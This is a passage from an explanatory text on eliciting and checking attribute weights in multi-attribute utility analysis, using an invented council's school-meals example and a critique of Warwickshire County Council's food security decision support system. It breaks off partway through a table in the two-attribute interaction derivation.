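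It is still unclear whether the gap between 45 and 40 reflects a real attitude to risk or is a product of the gamble question. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that their trade-off method could connect the two ideas, because its questions also compare the sizes of improvements but do so through choices between gambles. If an officer's trade-off answers put the halfway point near 45, the certainty equivalent of 40 is probably biased. If they put it near 40, the officer's caution goes beyond strength of preference, and a curve fitted to midpoints would leave out that extra caution.

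## Eliciting the weights and checking what they imply

The marginal utility functions all run from 0 to 1, so by themselves they can't show whether avoiding ten more admissions is better than closing another point of the attainment gap. The weights put them on a common scale. If an analyst elicits the weights by asking officers how important health is compared with education, the answer will be ambiguous, because it depends on how much of each the officers have in mind.

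A weight measures the value of moving an attribute from its worst level to its best, so it depends on the range between them. If the admissions scale stopped at 50, the weight of health relative to the other attributes should fall by 40 per cent, even though the officers would care about malnutrition as much as before, because the first 50 admissions bring only 60 per cent of the utility of all 100. For the same reason, as the Department for Communities and Local Government points out, safety can deserve a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe. Someone choosing between cars might give price little weight if the prices differed by £200, but a lot if they differed by £2,000.

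### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the officer imagines an outcome with every attribute at its worst level and chooses which single attribute to move to its best level. The council's officer picks admissions, and the analyst gives that move, or swing, a score of 100. The officer then scores the other swings relative to that one, and the analyst divides each score by their total, 250, to get the weights.

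| Swing | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 100 admissions avoided | 100 | 0.40 |
| From 0 to 10 points closed | 80 | 0.32 |
| From 0 to 5 incidents avoided | 40 | 0.16 |
| From a cost of £10 million to £0 | 30 | 0.12 |

The scores also have to make sense when added. The scores for disorder and cost add up to 70, less than the score for the gap, so the officer should prefer closing the gap by 10 points to both avoiding 5 incidents and saving £10 million. If the officer disagrees, at least one score has to change.

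The Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that a group first agree on which swing is largest. Everyone then writes down a score for each of the other swings without discussion, so each person forms a view before hearing anyone else's. The facilitator records the spread on a flip chart, and the people with the highest and lowest scores explain their reasons. After the group discusses the scores, the decision maker or a few senior participants decide the final score.

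### Trading one attribute for another

Swing scores are ratings, and an officer can write down 80 for an improvement without thinking about what they would give up to get it. In the trade-off method, the officer compares two sure outcomes, both of which cost £10 million and avoid no disorder incidents. One narrows the attainment gap by 10 points but avoids no admissions. The other leaves the gap unchanged but avoids some admissions. The officer says how many admissions the second would have to avoid to be as good as the first.

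If the officer answers 72, then k₁u₁(72) = k₂. Since u₁(72) is about 0.80, the weight of education is 0.80 times the weight of health. If the officer answers the same question with 31 for disorder and 22 for cost, the ratios are 0.40 and 0.30. The weights sum to 1, so k₁(1 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.30) = 1 and k₁ = 0.40, as with the swing scores. Unlike swing scores, these answers can be converted into weights only with the admissions curve, so an error in c causes an error in the weights. If c were 0.0017, the value after correcting for prospect theory, an answer of 72 would give a ratio of 0.74.

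The answers also depend on which attribute the officer adjusts. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weigh the rent of an apartment, its distance from work and its distance from shops. The attribute of middle importance had an average weight of 0.272 when people adjusted their most important attribute to match a full swing on each of the others, and 0.331 when they adjusted the other attributes to match a full swing on the least important one. The likely cause is that people start from the worst level and stop adjusting too soon. Stopping too close to the worst level makes the adjusted attribute look more valuable than it is.

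Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers, which gave 0.299. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so a figure in the middle may not be more accurate, but the analyst can see from the gap how much the weights depend on the questions. The analyst could also ask the council how many points of attainment are as good as saving £10 million. The weights above imply about 2.5 points.

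Sun and colleagues also repeated each question with the remaining attribute at its best level instead of its worst. The council's analyst could do this by adding 5 avoided incidents to both outcomes. If the officer's answer changes, an additive function can't represent the officer's trade-offs between sure outcomes. If it doesn't change, the analyst still has to test value independence with gambles.

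### The probability method

The probability method does use a gamble, which the officer compares with a sure outcome. The sure outcome avoids 100 admissions but closes no points, avoids no incidents and costs £10 million. The gamble gives the best level on all four attributes with probability p, and otherwise the worst level on all four. The sure outcome has a utility of k₁, the weight of health, and the gamble has an expected utility of p, so k₁ is the value of p at which the officer is indifferent. The analyst then repeats the comparison for each of the other attributes.

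This method also tests additivity. The analyst scales swing and trade-off weights to sum to 1, but the officer gives the four probabilities separately, so their sum can differ from 1. Value independence requires a sum of 1. Suppose the officer answers 0.50, 0.42, 0.24 and 0.18. These sum to 1.34, so no additive function fits them. Dividing each by 1.34 would produce ordinary-looking weights and hide the problem.

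A sum above 1 means the attributes substitute for one another, so each further success adds less than it would alone. The officer who preferred lottery B sees them this way. With two attributes, lottery A has an expected utility of ½ and lottery B has (k₁ + k₂)/2, so the officer prefers B if the weights sum to more than 1. The multiplicative function has a negative interaction constant when the sum is above 1.

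A sum of 1 doesn't prove value independence, since health and education might substitute for each other while health and disorder complement each other, and the two effects could cancel out. A sum above 1 doesn't disprove it either, because people tend to give probability equivalents that are too high. For example, an officer whose preferences satisfy value independence might have true weights of 0.40, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.12. If this officer judges gains and losses relative to the sure outcome and has Tversky and Kahneman's median attitudes to probabilities and losses, the correction formula for probability equivalents gives answers of 0.67, 0.55, 0.23 and 0.14, which sum to 1.59.

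The analyst can reduce this bias with lottery-equivalent questions. The officer compares two lotteries. One gives a 50 per cent chance of the outcome with 100 admissions avoided, the other gives a chance q of the best outcome on every attribute, and both otherwise give the worst outcome. The officer states the q that makes the two lotteries equally attractive, and the weight is 2q, so an officer with a weight of 0.40 should answer 20 per cent. If the four weights still sum to well over 1, and the officer also preferred lottery B, the analyst should give up the additive form.

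### Implied prices

Converting the weights to prices makes them easier to check, because few officers can say whether 0.40 is the right weight for health but many can say whether a price is reasonable. The cost weight of 0.12 covers £10 million, so each £1 million is worth 0.012 of utility. The first admission avoided adds 0.0146 to the marginal utility of health and therefore 0.40 × 0.0146 = 0.0058 to total utility. Dividing by 0.012 gives a price of about £0.49 million for avoiding that admission. The same calculation for the other benefits, with the values of c the officer gave earlier, produces these prices.

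| | First unit | Last unit | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission avoided | £0.49 million | £0.22 million | £0.33 million |
| Point of attainment gap closed | £4.4 million | £1.4 million | £2.7 million |
| Disorder incident avoided | £4.8 million | £1.1 million | £2.7 million |

An officer who would never spend £490,000 to prevent one admission has to revise the weights or the curvature. The weights determine the average price. If every price in the table looks too high, the officer probably scored cost too low, perhaps by judging money unimportant beside children's health without considering what else £10 million would buy. Raising the score for cost from 30 to 146 would reduce the value of preventing the first admission to £100,000 and the value of the first point of attainment to £0.9 million. If only the price of an admission looks wrong, the officer should lower the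 score for health instead.

The curvature determines how far the price falls from the first admission to the last. An officer may accept the average of £0.33 million but see no reason why the hundredth admission should be worth less than half as much as the first. With c = 0.0017, the price would fall only from £0.36 million to £0.31 million.

But c came from the officer's answers about gambles, and the officer may stand by those too. An additive function uses the same curve for gambles on admissions and for sure exchanges of admissions for money. If the officer would pay the same price for every admission, the curve has to be a straight line, and the coin toss between 0 and 100 has to be worth 50. If the officer insists on both a constant price and a certainty equivalent of 40, no additive utility function fits, whatever its weights.

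### Insensitivity to ranges

Many people answer questions about weights without paying enough attention to the ranges. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that, with both methods they tested, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. They measured the adjustment on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the full adjustment the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

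Errors of this size would matter to the council. If it shortened the admissions scale to 50 and the officer made only a third of the necessary adjustment, the score for health would fall from 100 to 87 instead of to 60. Avoiding 50 admissions would then seem to be worth £29 million, rather than the £20 million implied by the officer's original answers.

The index depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports experiments in which it was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. Fischer explained that the more a question makes people compare changes on different attributes, the more they take account of ranges. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggests another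 possibility, that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes.

Monat proposes accommodating this habit by setting wide scales based on the decision maker's experience and asking for ordinary importance ratings. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses between three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100. If the analyst spreads that $200 range over a scale from 0 to 10 but leaves the weight of price at 0.7, the cheapest car wins easily, although it is no better than the others on fuel economy, performance or style.

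Wide, fixed scales do protect against that mistake, and the council already uses them. But they don't make importance ratings reliable, because a rating is right only if the officer has the same range in mind as the analyst. Using swing weights on wide scales corrects for the range only once, although Monat also suspects that it does so twice. If the council extended its cost scale to £20 million, each £1 million would cover half as much of the scale, so the score for cost would have to double to keep £1 million worth the same.

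### Splitting an attribute

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides objectives into attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

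Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) gives an example of the size of the effect. When people weighted two objectives directly, one received an average weight of 0.53. When the researchers divided that objective into four attributes and the other into two, its average weight rose to 0.64. One participant's weight for it rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and other individuals' weights sometimes fell after a split, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular officer will react.

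One explanation for the splitting bias is that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes and then adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a correction on this idea. Suppose an officer's true weight for disorder is 0.16, but the officer moves only halfway there from equal weights. With four attributes, disorder starts at 0.25 and ends at about 0.21. If the analyst splits disorder into disorder in schools and disorder elsewhere, there are five attributes, so the two parts together start at 0.40 and end at 0.28.

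Pöyhönen attributes much of the bias to the numbers people like to use. Edwards's procedure gives the least important attribute 10 points, and someone using it might score four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the same person started from 100 for the largest swing, they might score them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The ranking is the same, but the top weight is 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. An analyst who sees a series of round numbers should therefore check a few of the ratios with trade-off questions. The analyst can also ask the officer to weight disorder once as a single attribute and once in two parts, and to explain any difference.

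### Whose trade-offs

So far, the weights have come from one officer. Edwards wanted them to come from the decision makers or from well-chosen representatives, because people who disagree about weights disagree about values. In Edwards's view, experts who disagree about how many admissions a programme will avoid are more like thermometers with different readings, so the analyst can average their estimates or discard a faulty one.

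Officers know the services and can sit through long interviews, but they are unelected and their answers may reflect their department's interests. When Edwards helped the US Office of Child Development plan its research, he had participants list benefits to children separately from benefits to the agency, because he had often seen organisations word goals about their own survival as if they were about their mission. Thirteen participants then rated the goals but still disagreed considerably about the most important ones, and the agency's acting director set the final weights.

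Elected members have a stronger claim, since they answer to voters for both the programmes and their cost. Edwards imagined candidates campaigning on lists of numerical weights, but members may be less keen. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, observes that politicians often prefer to stay flexible, and that explicit weights can reveal when they are favouring a project or an interest group.

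The Department for Communities and Local Government regards the choice as ultimately political, but suggests that weights should often reflect the informed preferences of people as a whole. That would mean asking residents, as the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân did for its energy policy in April and May 2020, using an online method called participatory value evaluation. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, which 45 citizens had helped to develop.

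| Option | Average points |
|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.1 |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.7 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.0 |
| Energy storage for the whole country | 13.0 |
| The market decides | 9.4 |
| The municipality becomes a major energy supplier | 4.7 |

Participants gave these points to whole policies, not to changes on an attribute, so the points are not weights. Someone who gave 40 points to storage may have wanted cheap energy, an unspoiled landscape or something else. The participants' written explanations help identify these reasons. A team of four recorded the values mentioned in each of 3,229 explanations from 876 participants. Cost-effectiveness came up most often, 509 times. Of the 433 mentions of nature and landscape, 269 were about large-scale generation in a few places.

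Liscio and colleagues used the points and explanations to estimate how each participant ranked five values. One of their methods used only the points, adding up those that a participant gave to every option relevant to a value. Because they had marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, it scored 100 for every participant, whatever that person had chosen. Giving priority to the explanations when they conflicted with the points brought the estimates closer to the judgements of human evaluators. But the method still produced only a ranking of values, which doesn't show how much money an avoided admission is worth.

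The English council could adapt the exercise by showing residents the worst and best levels and asking them to divide the 100 points among the four swings. Pöyhönen warns that biases are a particular danger in such surveys because nobody discusses the answers with the participants. A smaller group of residents could answer the trade-off questions in person as a check.

### Averaging weights or reporting separate rankings

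The simplest way to combine many people's weights is to average them. If everyone has the same marginal utility functions, a programme's expected utility under the averaged weights equals the average of its expected utilities under each person's own weights. Averaging gives everyone equal influence, and random errors tend to cancel out. But it treats moving from the worst outcome to the best as worth the same to everyone, because each person's utilities run from 0 to 1. A family that relies on school meals may have far more at stake than a household that only helps to pay for them.

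Averages can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averaged weights tend towards equality and don't describe individuals. This casts some doubt on a result from California. Edwards describes a study in which 14 people involved in coastal planning judged 15 invented applications to build housing. Eight leaned towards conservation, and six had moderate or pro-development views. When they rated each application as a whole, differences between the two groups over particular applications accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores. When Edwards calculated the scores from each group's averaged weights and value curves, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

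Edwards's explanation was that people judging a whole application concentrate on the features they feel most strongly about, while separate questions make them consider the rest. That is plausible, but averaging within each group may also have removed some real disagreement. The pro-development group's calculated scores correlated at only 0.67 with its first overall ratings, but at 0.87 with its second ratings of the same applications.

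Suppose half the council's residents give health a weight of 0.60 and education 0.12, while the other half give health 0.20 and education 0.52. Everyone gives disorder 0.16 and cost 0.12. The average weights equal the officer's. Three programmes have the same cost and effect on disorder. The health programme scores 0.8 on health and 0.2 on education, the education programme scores the reverse, and a mixed programme scores 0.55 on both. The programmes' utilities from health and education are as follows:

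| Programme | Residents who favour health | Residents who favour education | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.384 |
| Education | 0.216 | 0.456 | 0.336 |
| Mixed | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.396 |

The mixed programme has the highest average utility, and both groups rank it second, so it is a reasonable compromise. If it scored 0.50 on both attributes instead, its utility would fall to 0.36 and the health programme would have the highest average. Councillors who saw only the averages would not know that half the residents rank the health programme last, or that both groups would still rank the mixed programme second.

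Separate rankings give them that information. Danielson describes a panel on genetically modified crops that set out to learn why farmers, consumers and environmentalists favoured different options, not to reach a verdict. This can reveal options that everyone could accept, even though they are nobody's favourite. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests keeping two or more sets of weights when a group can't agree, since people with different weights may still choose the same option.

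Reporting 1,376 separate rankings would be useless, so somebody has to form the groups. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each person states how far they are willing to move from their own weights. An algorithm then links people with similar views until each group has weights that all its members can accept. In tests that included data from a participatory value evaluation, the agreed weights were substantially closer to people's own weights than a single consensus was. However, several groups will nearly always do better than one on that measure.

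A council with only a few dozen respondents can group them without an algorithm. It can start with groups it can name, such as officers, councillors, parents whose children would receive the meals, and other taxpayers, and then check whether the people within each group gave similar weights.

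## A county council's utility function for food security

Warwickshire County Council, which serves about 550,000 people in the English Midlands, has worked through several of these steps with statisticians at the University of Warwick. They wanted a computer system that would compare policies by their effect on household food security, meaning reliable access to enough safe and nutritious food. *Towards UK Decision Support for Food Security* (Barons, 2015) listed health, educational attainment and social unrest as the attributes that mattered most to the council. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the United Kingdom* (Barons, Fonseca and colleagues, 2021) added the cost of each policy and gave a utility function with a first set of scores.

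### The decision conferences

No single council department is responsible for food security, so delegates from twelve departments attended a series of decision conferences, workshops in which officials and analysts build a model together. The departments included public health, education, child poverty, emergency planning, legal services and libraries, and Warwickshire Police also sent representatives. The academics described the national situation, the delegates explained how it applied to Warwickshire, and the academics turned the delegates' answers into a diagram of causes. After several workshops they agreed on a version with 16 factors. Household income and food costs affect food security directly, while energy costs, benefits, employment and frost affect it through those two factors.

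Barons and colleagues rejected food bank use as a measure, citing research that had found it a poor guide to food poverty. The data were readily available, because charities record food bank use. The Trussell Trust alone handed out more than 2.5 million parcels in the year to March 2021. But survey figures that Barons and colleagues quote suggest that many food-insecure people do not use food banks. In 2020, 16 per cent of respondents in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were food insecure, but only 5 per cent had used a food bank or other emergency food. A count of parcels would also fall if a food bank closed, even if hunger had not fallen.

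The council chose instead to track the consequences of hunger, which public services already record. The health measure is hospital admissions with malnutrition as a main or secondary diagnosis. Admissions with malnutrition as the main diagnosis rose from 391 in 2007–08 to 780 in 2017–18. Barons and colleagues left out deaths to which malnutrition contributed, because an ageing population may be the only reason these are rising. The same objection applies to some of the admissions they kept, since malnutrition often accompanies cancer or dementia, and no food programme will prevent those cases.

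The proposed measure of unrest was the number of riots, which English law defines as 12 or more people using or threatening violence for a common purpose. Riots are so rare that a county will nearly always have none in a year and very occasionally one. Because only two levels are realistic, the marginal utility function has no shape to elicit, and the officers need only decide how much weight to give a riot.

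### The formula and the scores

Barons and colleagues judged it appropriate to assume value independence, and they don't report testing it by comparing lotteries. Strong and colleagues, who include one of the Warwickshire statisticians, defend the assumption. In their experience, the additive form closely matches decision makers' preferences in the vast majority of analyses if the analyst defines the attributes carefully. They may be right, but von Winterfeldt's subjects violated value independence in most of their choices.

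The Warwickshire function has exponential terms for education (z₁), health (z₂) and unrest (z₃), and a linear term for cost (z₄):

U(z) = a + bz₄ + (1 − e^(−c₁z₁)) + (1 − e^(−c₂z₂)) + (1 − e^(−c₃z₃)).

The constant a moves every score up or down together, and b sets the importance of cost. Barons and colleagues say they elicited the parameters, but neither the journal article nor the 2020 preprint, *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, gives the values of c. The journal's appendices describe the attributes and data sources and refer to a public repository of code and data.

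The function they computed had only two terms, health and education, with equal weight. They omitted unrest. The reason given in the preprint is a lack of data, while the reason given in the journal is that they had not yet held the elicitation sessions. They also left out cost, for the decision makers to discuss after seeing the scores. They predicted health and education from household income and food costs, using a regression fitted to annual figures from 2008 to 2018. The scores below are averages over simulated outcomes, and a lower score is better.

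| Policy | Score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2400 | |
| Food costs up 25% | 0.2808 | +17% |
| Food costs down 25% | 0.2091 | −13% |
| Food costs down 15%, household income up 15% | 0.2232 | −7% |
| Food producers' prices down 25% (preprint only) | 0.2161 | −10% |

Surprisingly, adding a 15 per cent rise in income to a 15 per cent cut in food costs, as in the fourth row, seems to have brought no improvement, and may have made the score slightly worse. Interpolating between the first three scores suggests that the cut alone would give about 0.220 to 0.222. Part of the explanation is that income here means the disposable income left after a household's spending. That was at most a few thousand pounds a head, so a 15 per cent rise adds at most a few hundred pounds. Income also had little clear effect on the education measure. The table therefore does not show that cheaper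 food does more good than higher wages.

The councillors also could not tell whether the cheaper food was worth paying for. A national subsidy that cut food costs by a quarter would be very expensive, and no county council could introduce one. The two policies that reduce food costs differ by 0.014 in utility, but nobody can convert that difference into pounds without a value for b. Discussing cost separately is reasonable, but the councillors then have to make the hardest trade-off without help from the function.

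### Separate expert panels

The 16 factors in the diagram fall under different specialties. Barons and colleagues grouped them under nine panels, including one each for the economy, food supply and weather. They named the Met Office for the weather panel. Each panel would keep its own models and update them when it had new evidence. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) sets out when a decision maker can combine such panels' results without building a single large model. Its two examples are the Warwickshire project and a European system for nuclear accidents. Both use value independence, although Smith and colleagues note that their method does not require it.

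The additive form suits this arrangement because it makes expected utility depend only on the average marginal utility of each attribute, even when the attributes are correlated. The health and education panels can therefore each report an average for each policy without knowing the other's figure. A panel reports its average forecast if the marginal utility is linear, but if it is exponential, the panel reports the average of e^(−cz) and so must know the officers' value of c in advance.

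Suppose food prices either stay stable or jump, and the panel on food costs gives each a probability of 0.5. The health panel reports an expected marginal utility of 0.7 if prices are stable and 0.4 if they jump, and the education panel reports 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are 0.55 for health and 0.45 for education. With the invented council's weights, health and education together contribute 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.364.

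If the utility function also contained the product of the two marginal utilities, the system would need more information. High food prices harm both attributes at once, so the average product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.27, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248. Even the 0.27 assumes that health and education are unrelated once food prices are known. If they are still related, somebody has to estimate how closely, and neither panel is responsible for that.

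The error can be much larger. In an example from Smith and colleagues, people fall ill only if food is contaminated and quality control also fails. Two panels each see only their own results for the same 100 items, and each puts the probability of its event at 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25 per cent chance of illness, but both events occurred in only 5 of the 100 items. An additive function would have needed only the two separate probabilities, which were correct.

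Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, counted the terms in a small version of the Warwickshire problem with four attributes and quadratic marginal functions. The expected utility had 36 terms in the additive form and 3,869 in a form that let the attributes interact. Both are quick to compute, but the interacting form requires the panels to supply and agree on far more quantities. Even the additive form required them to agree on some assumptions, such as that uncertainty about the average level of health was unrelated to uncertainty about how strongly health affects education.

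The panels further back in the diagram can't report only averages either. In the nuclear system, many modules passed a single best estimate to the next, which Smith and colleagues consider very misleading. In the Warwickshire example, if food costs have an even chance of rising or falling by 25 per cent, the average score is (0.2808 + 0.2091)/2 = 0.245. If a panel reported only the average change in costs, which is zero, the score would be 0.240, making the uncertain situation look better than it is.

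### Curvature in place of weights

An officer's attitude to gambles on an attribute is a separate judgement from the attribute's importance, but the Warwickshire formula uses a single parameter, c, for both. Moving a benefit from 0 to the top of its range, R, adds 1 − e^(−cR) to the total, so the more curved a benefit's function is over its range, the more weight the benefit gets. The table applies the formula to the invented council's three benefits, using the officer's own values of c, and compares the results with the weights the officer gave.

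| Full improvement | c × range | Utility added | Share of the three | Share under the officer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 admissions avoided | 0.82 | 0.56 | 26% | 45% |
| 10 points closed | 1.28 | 0.72 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 incidents avoided | 1.80 | 0.83 | 39% | 18% |

Disorder counts most because the officer was most cautious about gambles on it, even though the officer ranked it last of the three. If an officer had no aversion to risk on admissions, c would be 0 for health, the health term would be zero at every level, and the system would ignore malnutrition.

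The analyst could instead choose c to match each attribute's importance, but the curve would then misrepresent the officer's attitude to risk. If health keeps its value of c, disorder needs a c × range of only 0.25 to have the right weight relative to health. An officer with that curve would value an even chance of avoiding 0 or 5 incidents the same as avoiding 2.3 for certain, whereas this officer said 1.5. The analyst can represent both importance and risk attitude by scaling each term from 0 to 1 and giving it its own weight, as in the form used for the invented council. Barons and colleagues include such weights in their general account of expected utility, but not in the formula for Warwickshire.

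Without those weights, it is also unclear what "equal weighting" of health and education means, because the two measures differ greatly in size. The journal article's charts show health as a rate of roughly 5 to 12 admissions per 100,000 people and education as a proportion between about 0.18 and 0.27. With 10 admissions per 100,000 and a proportion of 0.27, if c is 1 for both, education contributes 0.24 to the score and health contributes 0.0001. If c is about 0.47 for education and 1,280 for health, each contributes 0.12. Both choices give the published baseline of 0.24, but under the first the council would be ignoring health.

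A further chart breaks the results down by attribute, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes to the actual score. The baseline total in the chart is 2, which suggests that Barons and colleagues divided each attribute's score by its own baseline value. This would make the two attributes look equal at baseline even if one contributes more to the actual score. The 25 per cent cut in food costs improves the chart's total by 20 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the scores. This gap may arise because one attribute dominates the scores, or because the chart uses medians and the scores are averages.

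### Low scores and risk

The Warwickshire measures count harms, and a lower score is better, so U is in effect a measure of harm. The score rises with malnutrition only if c is positive, and each term then flattens as the harm grows. This shape describes a risk-seeking decision maker, as did the sign error in the invented council's admissions curve.

Barons and colleagues intended the opposite, since they describe the decisions as risk averse and expect the system to favour policies that work well in a wide range of circumstances. Replacing each term with e^(cz) − 1 would achieve this, because each further admission would add more to the score than the one before.

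The mistake probably had little effect on the published figures. At scores between 0.21 and 0.28 the exponential curve is nearly straight, so the system was close to ranking policies by their average harm. The regression also counteracts the mistake. It predicts that malnutrition rises faster and faster as food costs increase, so an even chance of more expensive or cheaper food scores worse than no change. The wrong curve would matter more for policies with a small chance of a very bad outcome, where it is most important that the ranking reflects the council's attitude to risk.

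### Two definitions of education

The main text of the journal article measures education by the attainment gap index, which compares the average exam rank of disadvantaged pupils with that of other pupils on a scale from 0 to 10. For 16-year-olds in England, the index fell from 4.07 in 2010/11 to 3.66 in 2016/17. An appendix and the preprint instead use the percentage of 16-year-old pupils whom the Department for Education classifies as disadvantaged, mainly because they have recently qualified for free school meals. The scores almost certainly use this percentage, because the charted values, between 0.18 and 0.27, fit a percentage and are far too low for the index.

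But the percentage measures how many pupils are poor, not how much they learn. It also depends on the rules for free meals. If a quarter of pupils count as disadvantaged and the government widens eligibility so that 30 per cent do, the education term rises from 0.221 to 0.259 with c = 1. The system would treat feeding more children as a harm nearly as large as a 25 per cent rise in food costs, which added 0.041 to the published score.

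Changing the number of pupils eligible for free meals is a realistic policy for the system to consider, and Leonelli and colleagues used it as their example. They compared an increase, a decrease and no change in the number of eligible pupils in Warwickshire, and measured education by the percentage of pupils who passed a set of exams. With illustrative figures from the panels and an additive function in which higher is better, the increase scored 1.87, no change 0.62 and the decrease 0.51. The policy that came first on exam results could therefore come last on the number of disadvantaged pupils.

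The gap index is a better measure of education, but wider eligibility can change it too, even if nobody's results change, because some pupils move from one group to the other. Barons's 2015 proposal, the gap at age 11 between pupils on free meals and the rest, has the same weakness. Exam results for all pupils, or for a group whose definition the council keeps fixed, would avoid it.

### What a proof of concept can excuse

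Barons and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept, which excuses many of its shortcomings. They had eleven years of data, mostly national, although Smith and colleagues had said that figures for small areas within the county would suit the council best. The statisticians used simple regressions on public data in place of all nine expert panels. Equal weights are acceptable as a placeholder, and so is leaving out unrest. Better data and more interviews could fill all these gaps without changing the method.

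The faults in the utility function are harder to excuse, because perfect data would not remove them. The demonstration should show that the system can turn officials' preferences into a ranking that reflects them, but the published scores barely test this. Three of the four policies in the journal differ only in food costs, and higher food costs mostly raise both harms in the regression, so almost any function that treats more harm as worse would rank those three in the same order. Only the rank of the policy that combines food costs and income depends much on how the function balances health and education, and readers can't check that balance without the values of c.

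The faults would take little work to correct. The analysts would need to settle on one definition of education, add weights, reverse the curvature and print the parameters. The officers would need perhaps an hour to answer the weighting questions. The demonstration does show that the calculation itself is feasible, since a change in food costs passes through the diagram and produces a new score for each policy.

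### A COVID-19 system with explicit weights

Strong and colleagues' system for comparing lockdown strategies also assumes value independence, but its scores are easier to interpret. Its three attributes are the years of life lost to COVID-19, to delayed cancer diagnosis and to poverty. Because all three have the same unit and linear utilities, equal weights mean that a year of life lost counts the same whatever the cause.

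Strong and colleagues also showed how the ranking changes with the weights. When only deaths from COVID-19 counted, early lockdowns with slow easing did best. With equal weights on all three attributes, the best strategies avoided a complete lockdown. The ranking reversed when a year lost to COVID-19 or delayed diagnosis counted about 2.6 times as much as a year lost to poverty. Ministers can debate whether that ratio is reasonable. They could also reject some strategies without agreeing on weights, because lockdowns that eased quickly lost fewer years on both measures than lockdowns that never eased.

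The ratio is no more reliable than the forecasts behind it. Strong and colleagues counted 8.8 years of poverty as one lost year of life and assumed that people the pandemic made poor would stay poor for only a year. With linear utilities, an error in a forecast has the same effect as an error in a weight. If people stayed poor for two years, the poverty losses would double, and the ranking would reverse at a ratio of about 5.2.

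## When health, education and unrest interact

The additive functions in the Warwickshire and COVID-19 systems give a health gain the same value whatever happens to the other attributes. Officials may have good reasons to disagree, some for valuing a health gain more when the other attributes worsen and some for valuing it less.

Sick pupils may gain less from schooling. If so, closing the attainment gap by 10 points is worth more in a year when the council also avoids 100 admissions, and health and education interact positively. The utility function needs this interaction only if the same exam result is worth less to a child who is too ill to use it. Any effect of illness on the exam results themselves belongs in the forecast.

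A society that does badly on health, education and unrest at once may lose more than the sum of the losses from each alone. For example, a family can perhaps cope with a bad year for health if the schools are doing well, but not with a bad year for both. Doing well on one attribute then makes improving the other less urgent, so the interaction is negative.

A riot can close schools and drive employers away, so better health and exam results may be worth less in a year of serious disorder. This implies a positive interaction between avoiding disorder and each of the other benefits.

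An officer can believe both that sick pupils gain less from schooling and that failure in both health and education would be a disaster. These beliefs have opposite effects on the interaction between health and education, and the stronger one determines its sign. The sign may also change along the scale, for instance if the officer dreads failure in both but sees them as complements once both are tolerable. The half-range lotteries in the test of value independence can reveal such a change.

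### The two-attribute form

Let x be admissions avoided and y be points closed, with disorder and cost fixed. Utility is 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Suppose each attribute is utility independent of the other, meaning that the officer's preferences among gambles on one do not depend on the level of the other.

1. Preferences among gambles on attainment are the same at every x. For a fixed x, utility must therefore be a rescaled version of u₂, so u(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)u₂(y).
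2. At y = 0, u₂ is 0, so a(x) = u(x, 0) = k₁u₁(x).
3. At x = 0, the function becomes b(0)u₂(y), so b(0) = k₂.
4. With the gap closed by the full 10 points, utility is k₁u₁(x) + b(x). Preferences among gambles on admissions are the same here as elsewhere, so this must be a rescaled version of u₁. It rises from k₂ to 1, so it equals k₂ + (1 − k₂)u₁(x).
5. Subtracting k₁u₁(x) gives b(x) = k₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁(x).

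Putting a and b back into the first line, and writing Kk₁k₂ for 1 − k₁ − k₂, gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

The interaction constant, K, is negative when the weights sum to more than 1, positive when they sum to less, and zero in the additive case.

| Weights | K | Full education gain, health at worst | Full education gain, health at best | Even chance of both successes or neither | Even chance of one success or the other |
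|---|---|---|---|---|---|
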